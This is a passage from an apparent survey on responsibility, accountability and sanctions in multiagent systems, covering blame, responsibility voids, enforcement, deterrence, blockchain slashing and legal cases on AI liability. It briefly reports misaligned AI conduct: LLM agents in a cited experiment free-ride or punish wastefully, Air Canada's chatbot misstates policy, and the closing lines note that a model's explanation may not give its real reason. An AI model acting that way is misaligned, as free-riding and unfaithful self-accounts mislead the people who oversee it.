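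Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should expect to have, given what they know. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

### Omissions

The silent nodes in the table caused harm by doing nothing. With 180 nodes voting, 20 more would have to vote before any one silent node's vote became decisive, so k is 20. Halpern and Pearl's test treats voting and not voting as values of the same variable.

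Too many people fail to prevent any given harm for all of them to share the blame. A neighbour could have driven to the depot and collected the buyer's late parcel, so a model that includes the neighbour may count this omission as a cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) concedes that there is not necessarily a right model. In an earlier version of their work, *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015), Datta, Garg and colleagues use the parties' norms to determine which alternatives to consider. The neighbour had no duty to fetch parcels, so the neighbour does not go to the depot in the alternative where everyone follows their norms.

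Their later definition has the opposite problem, because it identifies causes only among the steps that programs took. A maintenance crew that did nothing would not appear in any cause, even though the crew's omission is the paper's opening example. The definition could include the crew only if the crew did something that mattered, such as certifying the plane as safe. Gössler's method can handle the omission directly, because it corrects the crew's behaviour by adding the missing repair.

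### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

A responsibility void is an outcome that results from several people's actions but for which none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, hold a person responsible for an outcome, or for some feature of it, under three conditions:

- **Agency.** The person can plan, act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- **Causal contribution.** The person's action was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that together were enough for the outcome.
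- **Avoidance.** The person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

Braham and van Hees give the example of two friends who arrange to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. Both contributed to the failure, but neither could have chosen a place with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible. Such failures can be serious. Braham and van Hees cite a case of sharecropping in India where a coordination problem may be one of the sources of poverty.

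Philip Pettit used a more disputed example, the discursive dilemma, to argue that voids exist. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) presents a version in which three committee members decide whether to interview a job candidate. They vote separately on three criteria and invite the candidate if a majority says yes to each.

| Question | Member A | Member B | Member C | Committee |
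|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the candidate a good researcher? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the candidate a good teacher? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Will the candidate do administrative work? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the candidate meet all three criteria? | No | No | No | **Yes** |

The committee invites a candidate whom every member considers unsuitable. Da Silva (2024) observes in *Responsibility Gaps* that each voter in such cases can deny responsibility by pointing to their own consistent votes.

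Braham and van Hees reply that any member could have voted no on all three criteria. That would have been the best way to avoid the invitation, and nobody did it, so all three members are responsible. The reply assumes that members may vote against their honest opinion on individual criteria to get the right result. If the committee requires sincere answers, members cannot do this, and there is again a responsibility void.

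Duijf and Van De Putte agree that the interview procedure has no voids if insincere voting is allowed, but they show that other procedures do. In their example, three experts advise the government on a farming policy. The government adopts the policy if it creates no inequality among farmers and its effect on food production matches the need, meaning that it produces a surplus when one is needed and no surplus when one isn't. All three experts say that the policy creates no inequality, that it produces a surplus, and that no surplus is needed, so the government rejects it.

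If the rejection was a mistake, nobody is responsible for it, because each expert did as much to avoid it as was possible without knowing how the others would vote. Denying that there was a surplus would help in some cases. But if the other two experts disagreed about whether there was one and both thought a surplus was needed, it would cause a rejection that the expert's actual vote would have prevented. Every alternative has a similar drawback.

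Duijf and Van De Putte prove that such voids cannot arise if a yes on any given criterion always counts in the same direction. The interview meets this condition because being a good teacher never counts against a candidate, but the policy fails it because a food surplus counts in the policy's favor only if there is a need for it.

Braham and van Hees prove that if a procedure with at least three possible outcomes has no voids, then either it has a dictator or responsibility can fragment. A dictator can bring about any outcome, whatever the others do. Responsibility fragments when the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. Suppose a hiring committee's vote ends in a three-way tie between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair's vote decides it for Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted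 for Alice is partly responsible for the choice of a theorist, but not for the choice of a man. For the member who voted for Charlie, it is the other way round.

Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids because a void lets culpable managers escape blame and gives nobody a reason to prevent a repetition. Accountability in Chopra and Singh's sense offers another way to deal with a void, because the government can require the committee's organisation to answer for bad advice whether or not any expert was responsible for it. This gives the government someone to complain to, though it does not make any of the experts guilty.

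### Who could have prevented the harm

Recent work in computer science often defines responsibility in terms of agents' strategies. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) defines an agent as responsible for a harm if the agent had a strategy to avoid the harm on its own. In ATL notation, this means that ⟨⟨*agent*⟩⟩ G ¬*harm* was true at some point before the harm occurred.

The paper uses an example with three factories whose waste may kill fish. In a simpler version, the fish in a lake die if at least two of the three factories dump their waste there. If all three decide at the same time, none of them can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other two may both dump. Nobody is then responsible for dead fish. If they decide one after another and see the earlier decisions, the result depends on who dumps:

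| First factory | Second factory | Third factory | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumps | Dumps | Either | Nobody |
| Dumps | Refrains | Dumps | The third |
| Refrains | Dumps | Dumps | The second and third |

In the top row, the first two factories kill the fish, but neither counts as responsible because neither could have guaranteed their survival. Braham and van Hees would hold both responsible because each could have avoided contributing. There is therefore a void here if responsibility requires the power to prevent the harm, but not if it requires only the power to avoid contributing to it.

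*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) examines whether decision procedures can completely avoid situations like the bottom row, where more than one agent is responsible. The paper describes this diffusion as generally undesirable. Its example is a procedure from the US Constitution that can be modified to remove the diffusion.

People also mean more by responsibility than the ability to prevent a harm. *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) describes two driverless cars that collide at a crossing. Either could have stopped, so both are responsible. They are blameworthy only if they knew enough to avoid the crash. A car is accountable only if it also had the task of avoiding the crash, and sanctionable only if it broke a norm that carries a sanction. This notion of accountability is narrower than Chopra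 and Singh's, which does not require that the agent was able to carry out its task.

The computation needed to find out who could have prevented a harm depends on how one describes the system. Checking an ATL formula is fast relative to the size of the model, but the model can be enormous. If 30 factories decide in turn whether to dump, there are more than a billion possible sequences of decisions.

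Committees have a similar problem. An analyst who checks directly whether one member did everything possible to avoid a decision has to compare the member's vote with every alternative, for every combination of the others' votes. Duijf and Van De Putte calculate that this can take 448 comparisons for three members and three criteria. With five of each, the same calculation gives about 32.5 million. Their theorems shorten the check by describing how each criterion contributes to the decision.

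According to Yazdanpanah and colleagues, blameworthiness is harder to establish than the ability to prevent harm, because the analyst must also work out what each agent knew. An agent's internal state may be hidden, and knowledge may be spread across a group. For example, a seller may know that a parcel contains glass, while the carrier knows that the road is rough. Together they could prevent the damage, but only if they tell each other what they know.

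## When no one is held to account, or sanctions do not deter

Even if a buyer can prove which seller disclosed the address and what harm followed, an autonomous party still has to hold the seller to account, and that party can decline. The marketplace might ignore the complaint because the seller pays it high fees, or the buyer might never complain because it would take a whole day.

### The regress of enforcement

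Chopra and Singh's approach requires that the parties be willing to hold one another to account. A designer can add a norm about sanctions, but someone must then enforce that norm. In their hospital example, one norm requires a charge nurse to mark a clean bed as available, and another commits the hospital to demoting a nurse who does not. They describe the second norm as simply another accountability requirement, so the hospital can violate it too. A health authority could discipline the hospital, but it would also need oversight.

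Adding levels does not produce a guarantee. Let *bad*₀ be the seller's disclosure, and let *held*ₙ mean that someone has answered for *bad*ₙ. Let *bad*ₙ₊₁ mean that 30 days have passed since *bad*ₙ without an answer, which is a failure by whoever should have demanded one. Then, for every n,

G (*bad*ₙ → F≤30 (*held*ₙ ∨ *bad*ₙ₊₁)).

This holds on every run whose clock keeps advancing, whatever the parties do, because *bad*ₙ₊₁ only records that nobody answered in time. The chain becomes useful if it contains an enforcer that cannot fail or does not want to fail. Even then, the enforcer can only threaten the parties further down the chain, not force them to act. For example, a regulator that always fines negligent marketplaces gives a marketplace a reason to pursue the seller, but the marketplace may prefer to pay the fine.

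### Who guards the guardians

Economists have met the same regress. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) distinguishes the game that the rules describe from the "true game", in which players can also choose illegal strategies. In the escrow example, the rules let the seller deposit the key or wait, but in the true game the seller can also bribe the escrow operator. At a Nash equilibrium of the game that the rules describe, no party gains by switching alone to another legal strategy, but a party might still gain by switching to an illegal one. Hurwicz therefore denies that Nash equilibria enforce themselves.

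He does not think the regress makes enforcement hopeless, and describes several ways it can end:

- **Physical devices.** Spikes at the exit of a car park slash the tyres of anyone who drives out the wrong way, without any guard.
- **"Intervenors".** Some people with power or influence, such as honest judges, want the rules to work and will discipline corrupt officials below them.
- **Voters.** Citizens can remove an elected supervisor who tolerates corrupt officials. They have a reason to do so because the officials are supposed to protect them.
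- **A circle.** Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so nobody is unwatched.

Hurwicz specifies that the circle works only if being watched makes a guard honest. Three guards who agree to share the treasure would defeat it. He describes a bribery scheme in which a similar agreement extended up a hierarchy. Members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. The scheme ended when higher judicial officials set up a sting operation, which also advanced their careers. Hurwicz relies on "casual empiricism" of this kind to argue that enforcement often succeeds, but he mentions Prohibition as a law that nobody ever enforced effectively.

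An automatic sanction is the software counterpart of the spikes. Suppose the seller leaves a deposit with a program that pays it to the buyer on receiving proof of a violation. The seller can still break the norm but cannot refuse to pay, so the payment is regimented. But the program needs evidence that it can check. Two contradictory signatures would be enough, whereas a private sale of an address may leave no evidence to submit. Someone also has to run the program, and anyone who can alter it or block the evidence can prevent the payment.

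### Punishing those who do not punish

Robert Axelrod (1986) tried to get people to punish violations by adding a metanorm, a norm that requires them to punish anyone who fails to punish a violation. He tested it in a computer simulation. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the simulation and ran it for much longer in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*.

In the basic model, each of 20 agents gets one chance to defect in each round. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. The agent knows in advance how likely the others are to see the defection. An agent that punishes a defection loses 2 points, and the defector loses 9. An agent's *boldness* is the risk of detection it will accept, and its *vengefulness* is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. Every four rounds, successful agents produce more copies of themselves than others do, with occasional mutations.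 The norm against defecting almost always collapses, because agents that leave the punishing to others score higher.

With the metanorm, an agent can also punish another for not punishing a defection, and the losses to the punisher and the punished are the same as when a defection is punished. Axelrod ran five simulations of 100 generations each, and the norm took hold in all of them. Galan and Izquierdo ran 1,000 simulations for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

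The cause is that the norm deters defection too well. If all 19 other agents punish every defection they see, a defector loses an average of 171 points times the probability that a given agent sees the defection. Defecting earns 3 points, so it is worthwhile only if this probability is below 3/171, or about 1.8%. The few remaining defections are therefore rarely seen, as are failures to punish them. Forgiving agents keep the points they would lose by punishing and don't get caught, so vengefulness declines until boldness is again an advantage. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10, the norm held in almost all runs, because more frequent defections exposed the agents who did not punish them.

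They also cut the penalty for not punishing, and the loss to whoever imposes that penalty, to a tenth of their earlier values, and the norm collapsed quickly. They consider the lower values more realistic. People may complain when someone arrives late to a meeting, but they seldom criticize colleagues who don't complain.

The model also stops the regress partly by assumption. A single trait, vengefulness, determines both how readily an agent punishes defectors and how readily it punishes those who let defectors off, so no agent can do the first but skip the second to protect its own payoff. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last without this link. On a marketplace the two habits are clearly separate, since many buyers complain about bad sellers but few penalise other buyers for staying silent.

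### Experiments on willingness to punish

The simulated agents punish because of an inherited trait. Economists have tested whether people punish others in public goods games, where each player can keep some tokens or put them into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among the players, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by contributing nothing.

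Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) had people play such a game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round. Contributions declined when players could not punish one another, and were much higher when they could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Players paid to punish even in groups whose members changed every round. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar experiment in 16 cities and found that in some cities, players also punished people who had contributed more than they had. Where this was common, allowing punishment did little to increase cooperation. A marketplace whose members are eager to punish may therefore drive out its honest sellers.

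Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave a similar choice to agents based on large language models. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between an institution with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that institution's pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6. If all seven joined the same institution, each contributed token returned only 0.23 tokens to the agent who gave it. Members of the sanctioning institution had another 20 tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away.

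The table compares four of the models with the people in a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their design on that experiment.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
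| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

Agents running on Llama contributed about as much as people did, but relied almost entirely on rewards. Agents running on o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, mostly avoided the sanctioning institution, and 69% of their contributions were five tokens or fewer. One explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff without sanctions.

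The payoffs also show how much agents lost to punishment. The paper mentions the second 20 tokens only for the sanctioning institution, but everyone must have received them, because o1-mini's agents averaged 39.8 tokens while mostly outside it. Without punishment, the average payoff would therefore be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution, since rewards only move tokens from one agent to another. Each token spent on punishment destroys four. By this calculation, Llama's agents lost about 4 tokens per round to punishment, and o3-mini's lost more than 10, which left them with less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

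These results are weak evidence of how current agents would behave. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini in this setting only once. The agents also could not talk to one another, and their identifiers changed every round, so they could not build reputations.

### When a sanction deters

Even a marketplace that is willing to punish may not deter anyone. Suppose a seller gains g by selling an address, has to answer for it with probability p, and then loses s. On average, selling the address earns the seller g − p·s more than keeping it private. A seller who cares only about average profit therefore complies if

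p·s ≥ g.

If the gain is €1,000 and p is 0.25, the sanction must be at least €4,000. A fine equal to the gain would leave the seller with an average profit of €750. If the marketplace also takes back the €1,000 whenever it catches the seller, the additional penalty must be at least €3,000.

The probability p covers every step from the violation to the sanction. It is 0.25 if buyers trace and prove half the disclosures and the marketplace acts on half the complaints. If the marketplace acted on all the complaints, p would be 0.5, and a sanction half as large, €2,000, would be enough.

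No sanction can take more than the violator has. A seller with assets of €2,500 can lose at most that amount and loses €625 on average, so selling the address still gains the seller €375 on average. Raising the official fine from €4,000 to €1 million would not change this. The legal economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem, in which people who cannot pay in full for the harm they may cause have too little reason to avoid it. To deter this seller with money alone, the marketplace would have to raise p to 0.4 or reduce the gain to €625.

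Limited assets also weaken deterrence after the first offence. A seller who expects to lose everything if caught has nothing more to lose by selling the entire customer list. The marketplace could require each seller to deposit €4,000 before trading, or to carry liability insurance. A deposit prevents sellers from hiding or spending the money, but it excludes honest sellers who cannot raise it.

Offenders can also avoid a sanction by returning under another name. If a new account costs €50, expulsion costs a seller €50 plus whatever its old reputation was worth. With p at 0.25, the old reputation would have to be worth at least €3,950 for the threat of expulsion to offset a gain of €1,000. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Members can protect themselves by distrusting every newcomer until it has built a good record. This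 makes an established name worth keeping, but it also disadvantages honest newcomers, because nobody can distinguish them from offenders who have changed their names.

### Deposits that a protocol can confiscate

Blockchains that anyone can join face both problems, since one participant can use thousands of identities. Proof-of-stake systems therefore allot votes by stake, so splitting a stake among many accounts gains no extra votes. The protocol also already holds the assets it may need to confiscate.

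Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, examine when confiscation can make an attack costly. They use "attack" to mean a violation of safety, in which honest participants confirm conflicting transactions, such as two payments that spend the same money.

Without later punishment, an attack can be cheap because the attacker needs the resources only for a short time. In a model by Budish, holding them costs less than twice the total rewards that all participants earn during the attack. If those rewards are €10,000 per block and the attack lasts 100 blocks, the cost is below €2 million, even if the equipment or stake is worth billions. An attack that made the currency worthless would ruin the attacker, but it would ruin honest holders too. Budish and colleagues also consider the evidence that double spending causes such a collapse to be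 weak.

They therefore define a protocol as "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if it meets two conditions when prices stay fixed:

1. Honest participants can always recover everything they have invested.
2. After any attack, there is a time at which the attackers can no longer recover everything they have invested.

Whether a protocol can achieve this depends on the network and on who stays online.

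| Honest participants | Message delays | Attackers' share of resources | Can a protocol punish only the attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May go offline | Bounded | At least 1/2 | No |
| Always online | Unbounded for an unknown period | At least 1/3 | No |
| Always online | Bounded | Less than 2/3 | Yes, with confiscation of stakes |

The first result relies on the same symmetry as the attack on Ethereum's inactivity leak. Either half of the participants must be able to continue without the other, so any rule that punished the guilty half would punish the innocent half if the roles were reversed.

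The second result is that, if messages between two honest groups can take arbitrarily long, the attackers may sell their stakes before the groups compare records and discover the conflict.

To prove the third result, Budish and colleagues add a third round of voting to Tendermint, so that honest participants receive proof of guilt before the attackers can withdraw. The honest participants then agree on a new starting state without the confiscated stakes. The protocol normally runs at the speed of the network, but recovery may take days or weeks if people have to contact one another by other means, which justifies Ethereum's long waiting period for withdrawing stakes. A protocol can also punish larger groups if it tolerates fewer silent participants. For example, a protocol that has to keep running only when attackers hold less than a fifth of the stake can punish attackers who hold less than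 four fifths.

"Expensive" here means only that the attackers lose part of their investment. The definition leaves out what they gain outside the protocol, so it does not establish that p·s ≥ g. An attack that costs them €30 million in stakes and brings in €40 million from double spending is expensive in this sense but still profitable. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, add that automatic confiscation may not deter participants who also control the process that carries it out, and that outside enforcement, for example by a court, may then be the only recourse.

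### Harm that no account can undo

Even if the buyer proves that the seller disclosed the address, the seller truthfully explains what happened, and the marketplace collects the full €4,000, a stranger still has the address. The sanction may also be far smaller than the buyer's loss, because it depends on the seller's gain and the chance of detection. For a buyer hiding from a violent former partner, perhaps no payment would be enough.

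Deterrence reduces such cases but does not eliminate them. A seller may act out of spite, or may be offered more for the address than the marketplace assumed when it set the fine. The risk grows with the number of sellers. If a buyer gives the address to 100 sellers, and each independently has a 1% chance of disclosing it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

Accountability can be enough where the parties can repair or compensate for the damage, as with a late parcel or an unreported free hospital bed. Prevention is needed where a violation would cause grave, irreversible harm. It is needed even more if violations are hard to detect, or if the violator has few assets or can easily change its name, because sanctions then deter little.

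Preventing violations of a safety requirement means withholding the power to commit them. For example, the buyer in hiding can have the parcel sent to a public locker and open the locker with a code, so the seller never learns where the buyer lives.

A liveness requirement is harder to secure because no device can make a surgeon operate on a dying patient. However, the hospital can keep a second surgeon on call. If each surgeon independently fails to operate in one emergency out of 20, both fail in one out of 400.

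## Justified violations and artificial agents as account-givers

A system that prevented physicians from disclosing anything about their patients would also block disclosures that ought to happen. If a patient tells his physician that he is going to kill a woman he knows, a warning may save her life, even though the physician has promised confidentiality. In *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, Amika Singh and Munindar Singh (2023) ask when a party may legitimately break a norm. They argue that the answer cannot depend on the sanctions in force, because sanctions should depend on whether the violation was legitimate.

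### Three tests for a violation

Singh and Singh adapt a theory by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which people can challenge what someone says in public on three grounds. Applied to the physician's warning, they become three questions:

- **Objective validity.** Are the facts as the physician claims? There should be evidence that the patient made the threat and could carry it out.
- **Subjective validity.** Did the physician sincerely believe that the woman was in danger, and act for that reason?
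- **Practical validity.** Was the disclosure right in the circumstances? Warning the woman may be, but telling her about the patient's other illnesses is not.

A defensible violation should pass all three tests. Singh and Singh look at how people apply them in court cases, where the parties have argued over hard examples for days or weeks. The physician's situation resembles *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and killed her two months later. The therapist had alerted the campus police but had not warned her or her parents. The Supreme Court of California ruled that her parents could sue, so breaking confidentiality can even be a duty. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), by contrast, nobody was in imminent danger, and the US Supreme Court upheld a therapist's refusal to hand over notes about a police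 officer who had shot someone. Singh and Singh add that nobody has a duty to break a norm to prevent harm they could not have foreseen.

One could object that the physician violates nothing, because the duty of confidentiality has an exception for threats to life. In KONT's notation, the prohibition would be

p(*physician*, *patient*, ¬*threat to life*, *disclose*).

With this norm, the physician owes the patient no explanation. If the norm has no exception, the patient can demand an explanation and argue that the threat was a joke. The hospital also doesn't have to foresee every emergency when it writes such a norm. Qualified safety allows for this because it requires only that someone answer for a disclosure, and the hospital may thank the physician after hearing the account.

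*Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) gives a similar example. A nurse must not administer a controlled drug without a prescription, but gives one to a patient who is flat-lining. The nurse may know that nobody will punish this, and may even win praise, but still has to account for it. Automatic sanctions do not allow for such an account, since they take a deposit from the nurse who saved a life just as they do from one who sold the drug.

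### A self-serving excuse

The three tests should also reject bad excuses. Singh and Singh consider a banker who breaks the bank's lending rules to earn a year-end bonus. If the banker admits to this motive, the excuse may well pass the first two tests, since the bonus is real and the banker sincerely wanted it. It fails the third because a personal bonus doesn't justify breaking the rules.

A more careful banker would claim to have acted for a family that needed a home. The family may have needed one, and helping them may have been reasonable, so only the subjective test could defeat the claim. But only the banker knows the banker's motives. An account-taker can look for indirect evidence, such as whether the banker bent the rules only in months when the bonus was within reach. The account-taker can use the tests to decide what to ask, but not to detect a lie.

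The practical test also leaves much to judgment. Singh and Singh describe a volunteer who helps poor borrowers apply for loans and overstates a client's income. They doubt that the large repayments serve the client's interest if the volunteer lies to help the client buy an expensive house. They think the same lie may pass all three tests if it is meant to offset the bank's bias against minorities. However, the second client may face the same repayments on the same true income, so the justification works only if the client can afford the loan and the bank would refuse it because of bias. Singh and Singh acknowledge that reasons can conflict and that judging them requires further questions about the trade-offs. They suggest asking a human in difficult cases.

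### Who decides what is legitimate

In Chopra and Singh's theory, an expectation becomes legitimate when the parties' organisation recognises it. Awkwardly, this means that even a cartel's expectations can be legitimate. If the sellers on a marketplace form a cartel to keep prices high, a seller that lowers its prices violates a norm of the cartel and has to answer to the other members, even though every buyer would want the lower prices.

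In their 2018 paper, Chopra and Singh offer a way to criticise the cartel. They call a system ethical by certain values at a given time if and only if its outcomes align with those values at that time. The values may come from another system, so the cartel can be ethical by the sellers' values and unethical by the buyers'. The definition doesn't determine whose values should prevail. Chopra and Singh also want designers to ask whether they have identified and engaged everyone with a stake in the system, but anyone the designers overlook still needs a way to be heard.

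Someone may also be able to judge an agreement without having standing to complain about it. Suppose a seller and a carrier agree on deliveries at three in the morning, which wake the buyer's neighbours. The neighbours are not members of the marketplace, and neither firm has promised them anything. To complain, they need a larger organisation that they and the carrier both belong to, such as the town. If the town prohibits noise at night, they can complain to it. Otherwise they first have to persuade it to adopt such a rule.

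Chopra and Singh adapt an example from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky to show how an authority can help. A lender uses an algorithm that ignores race but still rejects creditworthy Black applicants. In their version, a regulator calls the lender to account, finds that it broke no rule and was not negligent, and clears it. The regulator can then close the loophole and require lenders to report their outcomes every quarter. So an authority can demand an account of a bad outcome even if nobody violated a norm, although the new rules come too late for the applicants already rejected.

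The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a limit on what groups can demand of their members. As Singh and Singh summarise him, people ought to uphold a community's norms if those norms are special to the community, hold between individual members, treat members as equals and express concern for them. But a norm is unjust if it gravely harms people outside the group. By this standard, the neighbours' case depends on how badly the deliveries disturb them.

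Singh and Singh apply Dworkin's limit to a Colorado baker who refused on religious grounds to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. In their view, the harm to the couple outweighs any duty the baker felt towards his religious community. The law is less clear than they suggest, since the US Supreme Court ruled for the baker in 2018. It did so because a state commission had shown hostility to his religion, and it left open the broader question of whether such refusals are legal.

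A party may also violate a norm to change it. Singh and Singh follow the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who holds that activists must publicly explain why they disobey and must aim to end an injustice. A cartel member that secretly lowers its prices may just want more customers, but one that announces the cut and calls on the others to dissolve the cartel is already giving an account of its violation.

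### Software that gives its own accounts

So far the account-giver has been a person or an organisation. Chopra and Singh reserve the role for them and insist that one of them is accountable for whatever software appears to do. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to give and demand accounts themselves. *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, an earlier paper by Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, lists what an agent needs for this. The agent must know what others expect of it, answer questions about its past decisions, argue about beliefs and norms, and change how it reasons as a result. If its actions affect people, it must also take human values into account.

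In their earthquake scenario, the operator checks the supply robot's reason for its detour by questioning the rescue robot, which confirms that it was on an urgent mission. The next day the temperature drops, and a mapping drone loses power and falls. The operator's supervisor finds that the drone's battery check ignored temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country. The operator then requires every drone to use a check that allows for the cold.

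Cranefield and Oren draw several research challenges from such cases:

- **Standards.** The account-taker must decide what performance is good enough when speed, safety and cost conflict, and revise the standard as conditions change.
- **Bad luck.** An agent should be able to cite events beyond its control, but not blame chance for every failure. A council can defend storm drains that cope with a flood expected once in 20 years, but not once in 100, if this is accepted best practice. Nobody has settled how to represent best practice in software.
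- **Dialogue.** Agents need a shared protocol for "why" questions and for "what if" questions, such as what a robot would have done under a different norm.
- **Remedies.** Each failure can produce another rule that slows everyone down. In the scenario, all the drones get the new battery check, though perhaps only those from warm countries need it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Cranefield and Oren ask who can supply the explanation, and the robot is often the best source, while Chopra and Singh ask who owes it. Chopra and Singh also agree that the capabilities listed in the earlier paper are useful. The difference matters most for sanctions. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to work harder on tasks for which it may face sanctions. But software usually has no assets to lose, and a penalty changes its behavior only if someone has designed or trained it to avoid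 penalties. A seller could choose not to do this, so the buyer still needs a claim against the seller.

### The responsibility gap

For some machines, it may seem unfair to hold even their makers and owners responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagines lifts in an office tower that learn from the traffic in the building. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. His argument runs roughly as follows:

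1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so its maker cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Its operator often cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
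4. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so it will make mistakes even if its maker did everything right.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler programs cannot handle the same tasks.
6. There will therefore be a growing number of harms for which it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, replies that such a responsibility gap would result from human choices, not from the complexity of the technology. People would have to build and release machines that nobody can control and also accept that nobody answers for them, and the first decision doesn't commit them to the second. In some areas, the law already rejects the premise that responsibility requires control. Under strict liability, for example, a firm can owe compensation for harm it could not have prevented. Technology and Society's *Recommendations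 for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) likewise points out that humans decide whether an agent is reliable and safe enough to release.

Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that the lifts' manufacturer may be responsible for selling them without a proper warning, but he considers this a separate matter and doubts there would have been a safe alternative. For accountability, however, this matter is central. If the building's owner has promised the tenants a working lift, the tenants can demand an explanation for the half-hour wait even if the owner could not have predicted it.

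Johnson's reply does not show that someone is always to blame. If the manufacturer tested the lifts properly and the owner maintained them, perhaps nobody is at fault for the executive's wait, as in the responsibility voids that arise in groups. Even if nobody is to blame, there will be a gap in accountability only if people allow one. Johnson concedes that they might, but sees a good reason not to, since holding humans responsible keeps pressure on developers to make their machines safe.

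### A chatbot's false promise

A Canadian case tested whether a company could deny responsibility for its chatbot's statements. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page on the website, which stated that the airline did not grant the reduction after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to pay.

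In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. In Chopra and Singh's terms, the chatbot's statement was a dialectical commitment by the airline.

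The case is only a partial test of Matthias's argument. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It also found the airline negligent, whereas Matthias addresses cases where everyone took care. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not have to consider whether anyone could have predicted the answer.

Later law supports the same conclusion. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal court let a job applicant sue the supplier of screening software for discrimination, on the theory that employers had delegated hiring decisions to it. The supplier, as well as the user, may therefore have to answer for what the software does. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can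 still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further by making manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not cover a claim like Moffatt's for a lost discount, or a claim by a buyer whose only harm is that the seller's software disclosed an address.

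### Whether a model's account is true

Suppose the law makes the seller answer for its agent, and the seller asks the agent why it chose a certain carrier. If the agent runs on a language model, it will produce a fluent explanation, which may not give the real reason.

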